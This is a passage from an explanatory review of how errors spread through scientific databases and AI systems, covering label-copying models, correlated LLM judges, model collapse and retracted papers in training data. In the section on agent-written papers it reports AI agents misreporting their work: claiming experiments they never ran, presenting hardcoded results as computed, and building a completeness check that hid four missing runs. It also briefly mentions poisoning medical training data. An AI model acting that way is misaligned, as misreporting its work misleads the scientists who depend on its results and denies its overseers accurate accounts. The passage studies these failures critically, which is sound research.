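| Share of successful reactions identified | 46% | 85% |

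The test may have favored the model trained on random choices, because the test reactions were also random. A further laboratory test tried reactions that only one of the models predicted would succeed. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 attempts compared with 12 in 20. For six other amines, only the model trained on random choices made such predictions, and at least one reaction worked for each amine. Random data therefore helped mainly by revealing reactions that the other model would have missed.

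An ingredient's popularity can also be justified. Jia and colleagues note that researchers reported using polyethylene glycol to crystallize the protein in 36% of Protein Data Bank entries, but its success rate is 59%, so chemists may be using it too little.

### Missing failures

Of the 110 test reactions, 41 produced a good crystal. If the team had published only those 41, a model trained on them would have had no examples of failure. *Rolling the dice again*, the team's look back at the project, says that the chemical literature consists largely of successes and that models trained on it cannot predict which conditions will fail. The team had access to failures because its laboratory kept records of them.

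*Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* also says that reaction datasets systematically leave out negative results and failed attempts, but it does not measure how many. Counting them would require laboratories' private records or a list of experiments registered in advance, although mathematical models can estimate how much a gap of a given size would distort the published average.

A dataset that includes failed experiments can still be unrepresentative. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* analyzes 66,000 automated experiments, but most involved difficult reactions that chemists had already tried without success. Easy reactions are therefore underrepresented, and conditions that work well for them may look worse than they are.

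### Do language models favor familiar subjects?

Language models learn from the same uneven literature, so they may favor familiar subjects even without consulting a database. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' popularity judgments closely track how often something appears in their training text. Training on AI-generated text could worsen this imbalance, since rare cases tend to disappear first.

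*SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on human genes. The models were substantially more accurate on well-studied genes than on those with names beginning "LOC", which are provisional labels for predicted genes with few papers. Some of the difference may come from the names, since a descriptive name can reveal part of the answer. Giving the models relevant abstracts did not reliably help. When they had to list a gene's Gene Ontology terms, they tended to give fewer correct terms and more unsupported ones with the abstracts than without.

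A preference for well-studied genes could also affect diagnosis. In *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models*, Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave models the patients' symptoms from 1,353 solved cases of genetic disease, with up to 50 candidate genes per case, including the known cause. The models tended to rank genes with more ClinVar submissions higher. This is not necessarily a mistake, because well-studied genes may also cause more of the known cases. GPT-3.5 was more accurate when it judged random groups of five genes and its scores were averaged over repeated rounds. The models tested are now several generations old.

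Models may also favor some research topics over others. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score the quality of 73,489 articles from health and life science journals. GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work on surveys, patients and students. There is no agreed measure of the articles' true quality, so some of these differences could be deserved. But Gemma 3 27B scored machine-learning research relatively higher than GPT-OSS-120B did, so at least one of the models must be biased.

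Citations show a similar bias. In experiments reported in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), language models writing reference lists strongly favored papers that were already highly cited. An AI scientist that searched the literature this way would give well-known findings even more attention.

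## Mathematical models of how errors spread

An audit counts the errors in a database at one moment. Simple probability can show what may happen to those errors later, as software copies labels, sources repeat one another, and researchers combine records or search them for promising candidates. Most of the rates in the examples below are round numbers chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, not measurements.

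### Copying a label

*Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (Levy, Ouzounis and colleagues, 2005) describes two ways annotation transfer goes wrong. The new protein may have a different function from the protein whose annotation it was given, or that annotation may already have been wrong.

Suppose that a share *e* of the original labels is wrong, and that each transfer introduces a new error with probability *t*. An original label is right with probability 1 − *e*. After one transfer, the copy is right only if the original was right and the transfer was sound, which has probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *t*). Each further transfer multiplies the result by 1 − *t* again, so after *k* transfers:

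P(right) = (1 − *e*)(1 − *t*)^*k*

If *e* is 3%, *t* is 5% and *k* is 5, the share of correct labels is 0.97 × 0.95^5, or about 75%. About a quarter of the labels at the end of such chains are wrong, even though each transfer is 95% reliable.

The result depends heavily on *t*. Levy and colleagues measured it by hiding the label of each of 28,088 enzymes in turn and predicting it from the others. Copying from the most similar enzyme gave the wrong label in 0.45% of cases. They also tested a method that estimates its own confidence. Its error rate was 0.21% for the nine-tenths of enzymes where it was most confident, and about 9% for the rest. With 3% of the original labels wrong, the share of correct labels would be:

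| Number of transfers | *t* = 0.45% | *t* = 5% | *t* = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 92% | 88% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 61% |
| 10 | 93% | 58% | 38% |

The lowest rate is probably too optimistic for everyday use, because every enzyme in the test had a recognizable relative with a known function, and many proteins in public databases do not. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) compared each of 10.6 million bacterial enzyme records with the most similar protein that had the same label and an experimentally confirmed function. For 19% of the records, less than 35% of the sequence matched.

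Levy and colleagues suggest that software should not pass on labels with low confidence. Software can do this only if the database stores the confidence of each label. Goudey and colleagues report that annotation programs often calculate such a score but databases rarely keep it.

### From one chain to a whole database

Biologists call this spread of errors percolation, after the way a liquid seeps through a porous material. In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005) extend a probabilistic model from 2002 to databases arranged in levels and work out the quality at each level. According to Schnoes and colleagues, such models show that copying can seriously degrade a database that has enough errors to begin with. *Clustering the annotation space of proteins* cites an analysis suggesting that errors may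 spread exponentially as databases grow.

A much simpler model shows why growth matters. Suppose that each new record copies its label from a randomly chosen existing record. Its chance of being right is then 1 − *t* times the share of existing labels that are right. New records are therefore always slightly worse than the average, and they pull the average down. When a large database has grown to *G* times its original size, the share of correct labels is approximately:

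(1 − *e*) × *G*^(−*t*)

With *e* at 3% and *t* at 5%, a thousandfold increase in size reduces the share of correct labels from 97% to 69%. The share falls slowly, but it keeps falling toward zero as the database grows.

The most important assumption in this model is that software copies labels from any record, including records that are themselves copies. If it copied only from proteins that laboratories had tested, every inherited label would be one transfer from an experiment, and 92% would be right however large the database grew. Pfeiffer and Oesterhelt follow this rule when annotating salt-loving microbes, and UniProt's transfer rules also start from reviewed proteins. Adding experiments would help less if software still copied from any record. If one new record in five came from an experiment and the rest were copied from randomly chosen records, the share of correct labels would eventually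 settle at about 81%.

When labels are copied only from tested proteins, the nearest tested protein may be too distant from the new one for a safe transfer. In that case, Pfeiffer and Oesterhelt look for an intermediate protein that closely resembles both. If they find none, they give the new protein only a general label.

### Corrections that miss the copies

Both formulas also assume that nobody corrects a wrong label. In practice people do, but often only in the original record. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* (Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis, 2015) traces one error. A record released in May 2010 wrongly described a fungal protein as a fusion of a nuclear pore protein and the metabolic enzyme aconitase. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four records from other fungi appeared with the aconitase label, although those proteins belong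 only to the nuclear pore.

Schnoes and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they mapped their enzyme families year by year. Where a single protein had been mislabeled early, similar proteins with the same wrong label appeared later. Copying would produce this pattern, but the records do not show where the later labels came from, so some may have been independent mistakes.

Goudey and colleagues looked for the links between records that a correction would have to follow. Of 123 million bacterial records in GenBank, 73% listed the source of their annotations in a structured form. A tenth of those, about 9 million, still cited a source record that no longer existed or had merged with another. Some of the sources disappeared only because they were duplicates, so this is not an error rate. The count also leaves out sources that were corrected but not removed.

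There is also evidence that automatic annotation can improve as a database grows. Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, used later experiments to test UniProt's earlier automatic labels in 12 well-studied species. They defined reliability as the number of labels confirmed by new experiments divided by the number confirmed, contradicted or removed. Reliability rose steadily with each release. For the January 2008 release it averaged 0.52, compared with 0.33 for labels that curators had inferred without direct experimental evidence. The curators' figure was low mostly because UniProt had withdrawn one group of mouse annotations, and without that group it was 0.58.

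The measure behind the 0.52 counts every removal as an error and ignores labels that nobody tested, so the figure does not mean that about half the labels were wrong. The upward trend, which is more informative, conflicts with the simple copying model, probably because UniProt reapplies its rules at every release. A curator's correction to a rule can therefore reach every label that depends on it. In GenBank, correcting one record does not change its copies. Whether errors grow or shrink thus depends partly on whether a database stores inherited labels permanently or recalculates them.

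### Sources that agree

Copying also makes errors look better supported than they are. If a yes-or-no claim is as likely to be true as false, the odds that it is true are 1 to 1. A source that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to support a true claim as a false one, so its support multiplies the odds by 9. Support from three independent sources of this kind raises the odds to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. If all three copied one original, they provide only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the probability is 90%.

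Even a small risk of copying can greatly increase the chance of a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three sources share an origin and a 90% chance that they are fully independent. The probability that the claim is false then rises tenfold, from about 0.14% to 1.4%.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, extend this reasoning to questions with several possible wrong answers. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. A majority vote among the first three sources gives the right employer for four researchers and a tie for the fifth. The other two copy from the least accurate of the three, and adding their votes makes the majority wrong for three of the five researchers.

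Shared mistakes can expose this kind of copying. Accurate sources agree on true values even if neither copies the other, but independent sources seldom make the same mistake. If two independent sources are each 90% reliable and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers, they will give the same wrong answer about once in 1,000 questions. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, they will do so about 80 times in 1,000. Promponas and colleagues found an unusually clear example in 99 protein records that contained the misspelling "Putaitve". Related proteins often shared it, which suggests that software had copied the text. *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (Bell, Collison and Lord, 2013) applies the idea to whole sentences. It reports that UniProt records reuse sentences heavily, often without making the origin explicit,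 and suggests that tracing the reuse can help to find errors.

An AI scientist might ask several language models to check a claim instead of looking for more sources, but models also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on a task in which models judge which of two answers is better. They converted the average correlation between the models' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

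effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56. By this formula, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The formula describes how much information the votes contain and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, so adding weaker models can increase the effective number of judges without improving the vote. A group of 11 stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three leading models.

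*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as do models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that models' errors were almost as correlated between companies as within one. Outside science, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

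Agreement between sources reduces error only if the sources would be wrong for different reasons. A new experiment on the protein can therefore help check its label, but another database that imported the same label, or another model that learned from it, cannot.

### Conclusions that need many records

A research plan may fail if any one of several records is wrong. For example, an AI scientist designing a drug experiment may rely on the function of the target protein, its structure, the identity of the gene and the measured strength of a known drug. If a plan needs ten records and each is right with probability 95%, the chance that all ten are right is:

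0.95^10 ≈ 60%

If an argument depends on ten records whose errors are independent, each record has to have about a 99.5% chance of being right for there to be a 95% chance that all ten are. An error rate that seems acceptable for looking up one fact can therefore be too high for a long argument.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the ten records tend to be wrong together, the chance that all are right increases, up to a maximum of 95%. In the worst case, the errors never overlap, and their probabilities add up to 50%, leaving a 50% chance that all ten are right. Shared origins therefore improve the odds that a long list of necessary records contains no error, even though they weaken the case for a claim that several sources support.

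Whether every record is necessary matters even more. The 60% is the chance that all the records are right, not the chance that the conclusion is right. A plan may still work if a drug's measured strength is slightly off, but not if the target protein is wrong. A second line of evidence also helps. If two separate chains of ten records support the same conclusion, and one sound chain is enough, the chance that at least one contains no errors is about 84%.

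Checking the records along the way has a larger effect. If a check fixes four out of five errors, each record becomes 99% reliable, and the chance that all ten are right rises to about 90%.

### Searches for the best candidates

Searching a database for exceptional results can concentrate its errors. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 entries are invalid, and a search returns 20% of the invalid entries but only 1% of the valid ones. It will return 200 invalid entries and 90 valid ones, so about 69% of the entries it returns are invalid, compared with 10% of the whole database.

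The crucial assumption is that invalid entries are 20 times as likely as valid ones to pass. If both were equally likely to pass, 10% of the hits would be invalid, the same as in the database. If errors usually made a candidate look worse, the share would be below 10%. In screens of metal-organic frameworks, 52% of the top candidates were invalid, which implies a much smaller difference. If 40% of the entries in those databases were invalid, they were only about 1.6 times as likely as valid ones to be chosen.

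Errors do not have to favor good results on average to gain an advantage. Suppose that valid and invalid entries have the same average score and that both follow a bell curve, but that invalid scores are spread twice as widely. If 10% of entries are invalid, the strictness of the screen changes the outcome:

| Cutoff, in standard deviations of valid scores above the average | Valid entries that pass | Invalid entries that pass | Share of hits that are invalid |
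|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 85% |

A stricter screen makes the problem worse in this example, because the most extreme scores come mostly from errors. An AI scientist that searches millions of entries and keeps only the top few would be especially likely to select errors.

A follow-up check can reverse the effect if it tests something the screen did not. In the example with 290 hits, a check that rejected 90% of the invalid hits and 5% of the valid ones would leave about 20 invalid and 86 valid, so 19% of the remaining hits would be invalid. Repeating the original calculation on the same faulty files would not help, because the same candidates would pass again.

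### The null result gap

The remaining model deals with failures that are missing from the literature. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI scientists inherit an overly positive picture of research and may exaggerate it. Chauhan defines the null result gap, Δ, for the hypotheses in the published literature:

Δ = share that the literature presents as successful − share that are true or replicate successfully

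For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful. When a project repeated 100 psychology studies, about 36% replicated, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan gives rougher estimates of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

These figures depend on treating a failed replication as a sign that the hypothesis is false, but the repeat study may have been too small or used different conditions. The two percentages for psychology also may not describe the same studies. Despite its name, the gap does not count missing null results. If a field published only true positive findings, both shares would be 100% and the gap would be zero, but an AI scientist could not learn from that literature which experiments fail.

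Chauhan then models a system that retrieves papers, writes a synthesis and uses another model to evaluate it. Each stage has a multiplier for how strongly it favors positive evidence, and the amplification index is their product:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

The multipliers are assumptions, and Chauhan acknowledges that nobody has measured them in a working AI scientist. They draw on related studies, but some of the connections are weak. The 1.4 for retrieval rests partly on a finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. That bias shapes the literature before any search begins, so including it in the retrieval multiplier risks counting it twice. The 1.3 for writing has better support, since one study found that language models overgeneralized scientific claims in 26% to 73% of summaries. The 1.2 for evaluation draws on evidence that AI judges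 prefer longer answers and are swayed by the order of the answers, but neither bias necessarily favors positive findings.

Chauhan shows that lower multipliers still give products of 1.52 and 1.33. This does not test the central claim, because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the model cannot describe a system that reduces the bias. A system that deliberately searched for failed replications might have a retrieval multiplier of 0.6. With Chauhan's other two values, the product would be 0.94, a slight reduction in bias.

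The paper also uses the same symbol for the index, which it defines as the product of the multipliers (2.18), and for that product times the gap (0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22). A difference between two shares cannot exceed 1, so 1.22 cannot be the size of the gap after amplification. Chauhan says 1.22 is not a probability and interprets it as a sign of saturation, but this leaves its meaning unclear.

One way to avoid impossible values is to apply the multiplier to the odds that a piece of evidence is positive. In the psychology example, 92% corresponds to odds of 11.5 to 1, and multiplying by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or 96%. The gap grows only from 0.56 to 0.60 because the literature was already almost entirely positive. A literature with 60% positive results would shift to 77%. In this version of the model, AI scientists would do the most additional damage in fields where the published evidence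 is still mixed.

Chauhan's qualitative argument does not depend on the index. For example, early studies supported ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily weakens it, but a large 2016 replication across many laboratories found little evidence of the effect. An AI scientist that retrieved only the early papers could propose new treatments based on ego depletion without fabricating anything. If other systems then cited its proposal as separate support, they would repeat the mistake of counting copied sources as independent.

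Databases of failed experiments would narrow the gap at its source if AI scientists retrieved those records and gave them proper weight. Chauhan proposes measuring this by giving systems collections of papers with a known share of null results and checking how each stage changes that share. The measured values could replace the assumed multipliers. However, these tests would cover only one pass through the literature. The gap could widen further if later systems relied on unverified AI-written papers, much as models can deteriorate when they train on their own output.

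## Experiments on models trained on AI-generated records

Some databases already contain labels that AI models predicted, and future models will learn from these labels. To study the possible effects, researchers train a model, have it generate data, train the next model on those data, and repeat. In many of these experiments, the later models stop producing rare cases and then become less accurate in general, which researchers call model collapse.

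### How rare categories disappear

A model can lose rare cases without producing a single false record. Suppose a database has 10,000 protein records, and only one belongs to a certain rare family. A model learns exactly how common each family is and generates 10,000 new records at random in the same proportions. The chance that none of them belongs to the rare family is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

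If that happens, the next model is not trained on the family and cannot generate it, so the family is permanently lost. A family that survives faces a similar risk in the next round.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the odds over many rounds. If a family starts with *c* records, the chance that it still exists after *k* rounds is approximately:

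1 − e^(−*c* × *g*)

Here *g* depends only on the number of rounds. It is 1 after one round, about 0.17 after ten and about 0.02 after a hundred. The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Records at the start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 86% |

A family's expected share stays constant in this model, so the rare families that survive become more common than they should be. A family that starts with one record and survives ten rounds has about six records on average.

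Suresh and colleagues conclude that a model of this kind would take a very long time to lose common items. Real language models can lose items faster because they learn the proportions imperfectly and because the software that generates their text often leaves out the least likely words.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They showed that rare cases disappear when each model learns from the previous model's output. *Position*, a critical review of this research by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), describes a language-model experiment from a 2023 version of the *Nature* paper. The models' error on real text rose at first, then leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models also began to write passages that the first model would never have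 produced.

### Keeping the real data

In the protein example, each model learns only from the previous model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if the original data stay in the training set. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model generate a new collection of the same size, and then either replaced the old data with the new stories or added the new stories to the old data. Error on held-out stories increased from round to round when they replaced the data, but stayed the same or fell when they added to the data.

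The added data also made the training set larger, which could have explained the result. The team therefore trained other models on equally large sets that contained only generated stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple mathematical model shows why keeping the data helps. Each round of generation adds random noise. If every round replaces the data, each one adds the same amount of squared error, so ten rounds add up to ten times the first model's error. If the data accumulate, the newest batch in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total. Its noise then shifts the result by 1/*i* as much, and the squared error grows by about 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. With growing but purely generated data, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which increases slowly but without limit:

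| Training data | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each round replaces the last | 10 | 100 |
| Generated data only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Real data kept, generated data added | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The errors are multiples of the first model's error. Ott (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for simple models in the master's thesis *Context Collapse*. These models collapse unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data stay in use.

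Keeping the real data did not prevent every loss. In an experiment with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when the data accumulated. The models continued to vary major features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

### Disagreement over the term

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some papers define it as any increase in error, others as error that grows without limit, and others as the loss of rare cases. As a result, researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The research team called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because the error had stopped rising.

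Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on developers discarding their real data after every round, which large language model developers do not do. Schaeffer also helped lead the study that found accumulation prevents collapse, so the two papers are not independent. Their argument is strongest for models that learn from huge collections of web text. A small specialist model that a hospital retrains on its latest notes could come closer to the conditions of the replacement experiments.

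Even Schaeffer and colleagues regard the loss of rare cases as a serious threat. This kind of collapse matters most for scientific databases, and average accuracy can hide it. If rare protein families together make up 0.1% of the records, a model could get every one of them wrong and still be 99.9% accurate.

### Five generations of medical reports

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied repeated training on AI-generated medical data and analyzed more than 800,000 synthetic data points. They trained a first model on real records and then four more generations, each only on the previous generation's output. Every generation started from the same general-purpose model, so any decline had to come from the training data.

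One experiment used 216,307 chest X-ray reports and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The number of different words in the reports fell from 12,078 in the first generation to about 200 in the last. By then, three of the ten medical conditions the team tracked (masses, nodules and fractures) no longer appeared in the sampled reports. Those reports mostly mentioned pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts, which are the most common diagnoses.

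A larger model, Qwen3-8B, failed differently on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, but much of the increase was irrelevant text. Terms that distinguish the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, although a check that only counted different words would have shown an improvement.

The team also tested a model that writes reports from X-ray images. Every generation used the same 9,781 real X-rays, and only the reports used for training changed. By the last generation, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique.

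To measure false reassurance, the team looked for reports that stated "no acute findings" even though the X-ray's labels included a critical finding, such as a collapsed lung. The rate of such reports rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The paper is unclear on whether these are percentages of all reports or only of reports on X-rays with a critical finding. The average detection rate for five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%.

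The paper states in one place that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, and in another that it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%, which is hard to reconcile. It also states that 95.2% of the last generation's reports described the X-ray as normal. The measurement software may be responsible. It searched for keywords and checked only the preceding 30 characters for a negation, so it could count "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax" as a collapsed lung. If nearly every report contained a sentence like this, the software would find collapsed lungs in nearly all of them. The measured loss of variety in the reports does not depend on this software, so it is better established than the exact detection rates.

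Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries without knowing which generation of the model had produced each one. They had to change 57% of the text even when the model was trained on real summaries, which suggests that it was weak to begin with. For the last two generations, they changed 88% of the text.

### Which remedies worked

He and colleagues tested three remedies on a smaller set of X-ray reports. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real reports (lower is better). The first model scored about 5.4, and the fourth generation after it scored as follows:

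| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 5,000 generated reports | 211.5 |
| Generated reports only, increasing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 5,000 reports, 25% real | 8.2 |
| 5,000 reports, 50% real | 6.8 |
| 5,000 reports, 75% real | 6.2 |

More generated data made the problem worse, while a modest share of real data removed most of the increase in perplexity. The third remedy was a filter that kept the generated reports most similar to real ones, along with the most unusual real reports. With 25% real data, the filter barely changed perplexity but increased the vocabulary from 43 words to 93. That is still a tiny fraction of the thousands of words the first model used, although the paper describes the result as effectively preserving diversity.

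In a separate experiment, the team trained models to generate X-ray images. The share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70% over the generations. Mixing in 50% real images restored the original balance, but 75% real images best preserved the range of ages.

These experiments show what can happen when nobody checks AI-written records and new models train almost entirely on them. He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination in real hospitals may be more gradual. Their main experiments also replace all the real data, the assumption that Schaeffer and colleagues criticize.

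### Molecules, proteins and genomes

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a similar test on chemical data. They trained a model on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules and repeated the loop eight times. When generated shapes replaced the real ones, error increased sharply in the first round on synthetic data and then changed little. When the generated shapes were added to the real ones, error remained roughly constant. They measured average error, so the results do not show whether the models stopped generating unusual molecules.

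Much less is known about proteins and genomes. Pop and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had studied how much model collapse affects the classification tasks common in computational biology, such as assigning functions to proteins.

UniProt could already create a loop in which models train on earlier models' predictions. Google's ProtNLM model has named more than 28 million of its proteins, nearly 50 for every reviewed entry. The reviewed entries remain available, so this is closer to adding data than to replacing it. But a model trained on all of UniProt would still train on far more predicted names than reviewed ones. If ProtNLM's predictions were skewed toward common names, later models could learn the same bias.

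UniProt's evidence tags are meant to let users separate predictions from better-supported annotations. Pop and colleagues say it is unclear whether people who build training sets routinely use such tags. They praise InterPro for prominently flagging protein family summaries that a language model wrote. These labels help only if the program that downloads the data keeps them.

When AI-generated text is not labelled, software can look for statistical signs of it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares a collection of English text with writing from before AI text became common. It measures the variety of words, the number of rare phrases, and how closely three small language models agree on how predictable the text is, and flags collections that differ too much from the older writing. In a small test, contaminated training data did not make a model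 less accurate, so the benefit of removing the flagged text remains unproven. Removing too much also risked discarding genuine text. The tool was not designed for protein names or DNA sequences.

False content can cause harm in much smaller amounts than these experiments use. A tiny share of deliberately false medical text in training data can make a language model repeat more medical errors without lowering its scores on standard tests. Checking the model's answers against a trusted database of medical facts can catch many of these errors.

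### Errors in papers by AI agents

AI agents can also add errors to the scientific record by writing papers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Into the Unknown* with 15 unsolved research problems from scientists in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each received a published or recent paper, its code and data, and a follow-up question from one of its authors. They had to run computer experiments and write a new paper.

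Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, and none met all the scientists' requirements. A paper could have several defects. The three most common kinds and the rarest were:

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper did not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the records | 85 |
| The paper claimed work that the agent had not completed | 68 |
| Results were written into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

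In one case, an agent planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from that program's list instead of the original plan. The check showed that all 41 runs were finished, and the four missing experiments went unnoticed.

The check was strict, since a paper failed if it violated a single rule. But even if passing 90% of the rules had been enough, 104 papers would have failed. GPT-6 Astra passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

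GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had 30 of the papers graded again by Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked the groups of agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the exact number of failures depends on which model does the grading.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked by hand where the numbers in 18 of the papers came from. They found 53 numerical claims without proper support. In 47 of these, the number appeared in the agent's files but described something else. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that such misattribution accounts for 81% of unsupported numbers. For example, one paper stated that a method needed 1.57 times as many quantum operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was the duration of a step in seconds. Another paper reported a result from the baseline run, used for comparison,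 as a result of its proposed method.

Misattributed numbers are hard to catch because they look plausible and have a real source. A search for the number anywhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. The team's own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. It approved 85 claims, of which 78 were correct, but these were only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also correct. A database that rejected every number the checker could not confirm would lose much correct data.

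The 135 papers were written for a test, so they do not show how common such defects are in published work. A smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), examined the code and model outputs behind two agent-written papers and found no significant attempts to cheat. The agents started with more impressive claims and dropped them when the evidence was negative.

### Harm through training and through retrieval

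A misattributed number can cause harm without becoming part of any model's training data. If an AI scientist retrieves the paper and uses the number in a calculation, its result may be wrong that same day. Harm through retrieval differs from harm through training in several ways:

| | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| When it can start | After a new model has learned from the record | As soon as an agent finds the record |
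| What it affects | Potentially any answer from the model | Work that uses the record |
| How to trace it | Difficult, because a model does not store the source of each claim | Possible if the agent logs what it retrieved |
| What correcting the record does | Nothing until developers update the model | Protects later searches that return the corrected version |

The experiments on model collapse therefore provide little evidence about harm through retrieval. Keeping real data in the training set does not help an agent that retrieves a false record and believes it. A retrieval error can also cause harm without building up over many rounds of training.

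AI output can still circulate between systems that are never retrained. One agent might summarize a paper, a second summarize that summary, and a third cite the result. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies this kind of repeated processing by a fixed model. It notes that sentence variety can increase as well as decrease, so the loss of variety seen in model collapse is not inevitable here. But several differently worded summaries can all repeat the same wrong number.

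*Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that the AI-generated text people and institutions choose to keep becomes training data for future models. If an agent's misattributed number enters a database and stays there, it can mislead both the agents that retrieve it and the models later trained on it.

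## Tests of AI tools on retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, copies remain on websites, in search indexes and in training datasets. An AI tool that has the paper but not the retraction notice has no obvious reason to doubt the findings. Researchers have tested whether models can recall which papers were retracted, how models judge a retracted paper given to them, and which papers AI search tools cite.

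### Why retraction notices fail to reach models

Journals typically publish information about a retraction separately from the paper (Hauschke and Nazarovets, 2025). MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) adds that publishers mark retractions in very different ways and that copies of papers are scattered across preprint servers and other websites. Software that collects papers can therefore easily collect a paper without its retraction notice. A model also cannot learn during training about a retraction that came after its training data ended.

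In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. Gracia estimated that the collection contained about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. An AI model made the judgements behind these figures, and the first check of the matching method fell short of the study's target. A larger check then found that 145 of 150 matches were correct.

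Not all of these papers have false findings, since a plagiarized result may still be true. The retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matched papers, plagiarism for 11%, and duplicate publication for 10%.

Another of Gracia's experiments suggests that models can use a correction when it is labeled as one. The experiment used passages of European Union law that had later received official corrections, not scientific papers. It gave five models the original and corrected versions side by side and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose correctly 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When labels gave each version's date and identified the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time, and the smallest 65% of the time. The labels made the task very easy, and the experiment does not show whether adding them to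 training data would help.

Retraction data are themselves incomplete and sometimes wrong. Retraction Watch maintains a large database of retractions by hand, but its cofounder told MIT Technology Review that nobody has the resources to make such a database comprehensive. Portenoy (2024) reports in *Retractions data update* that OpenAlex, a free catalog of research, once marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had received only corrections or expressions of concern.

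### What models know without searching

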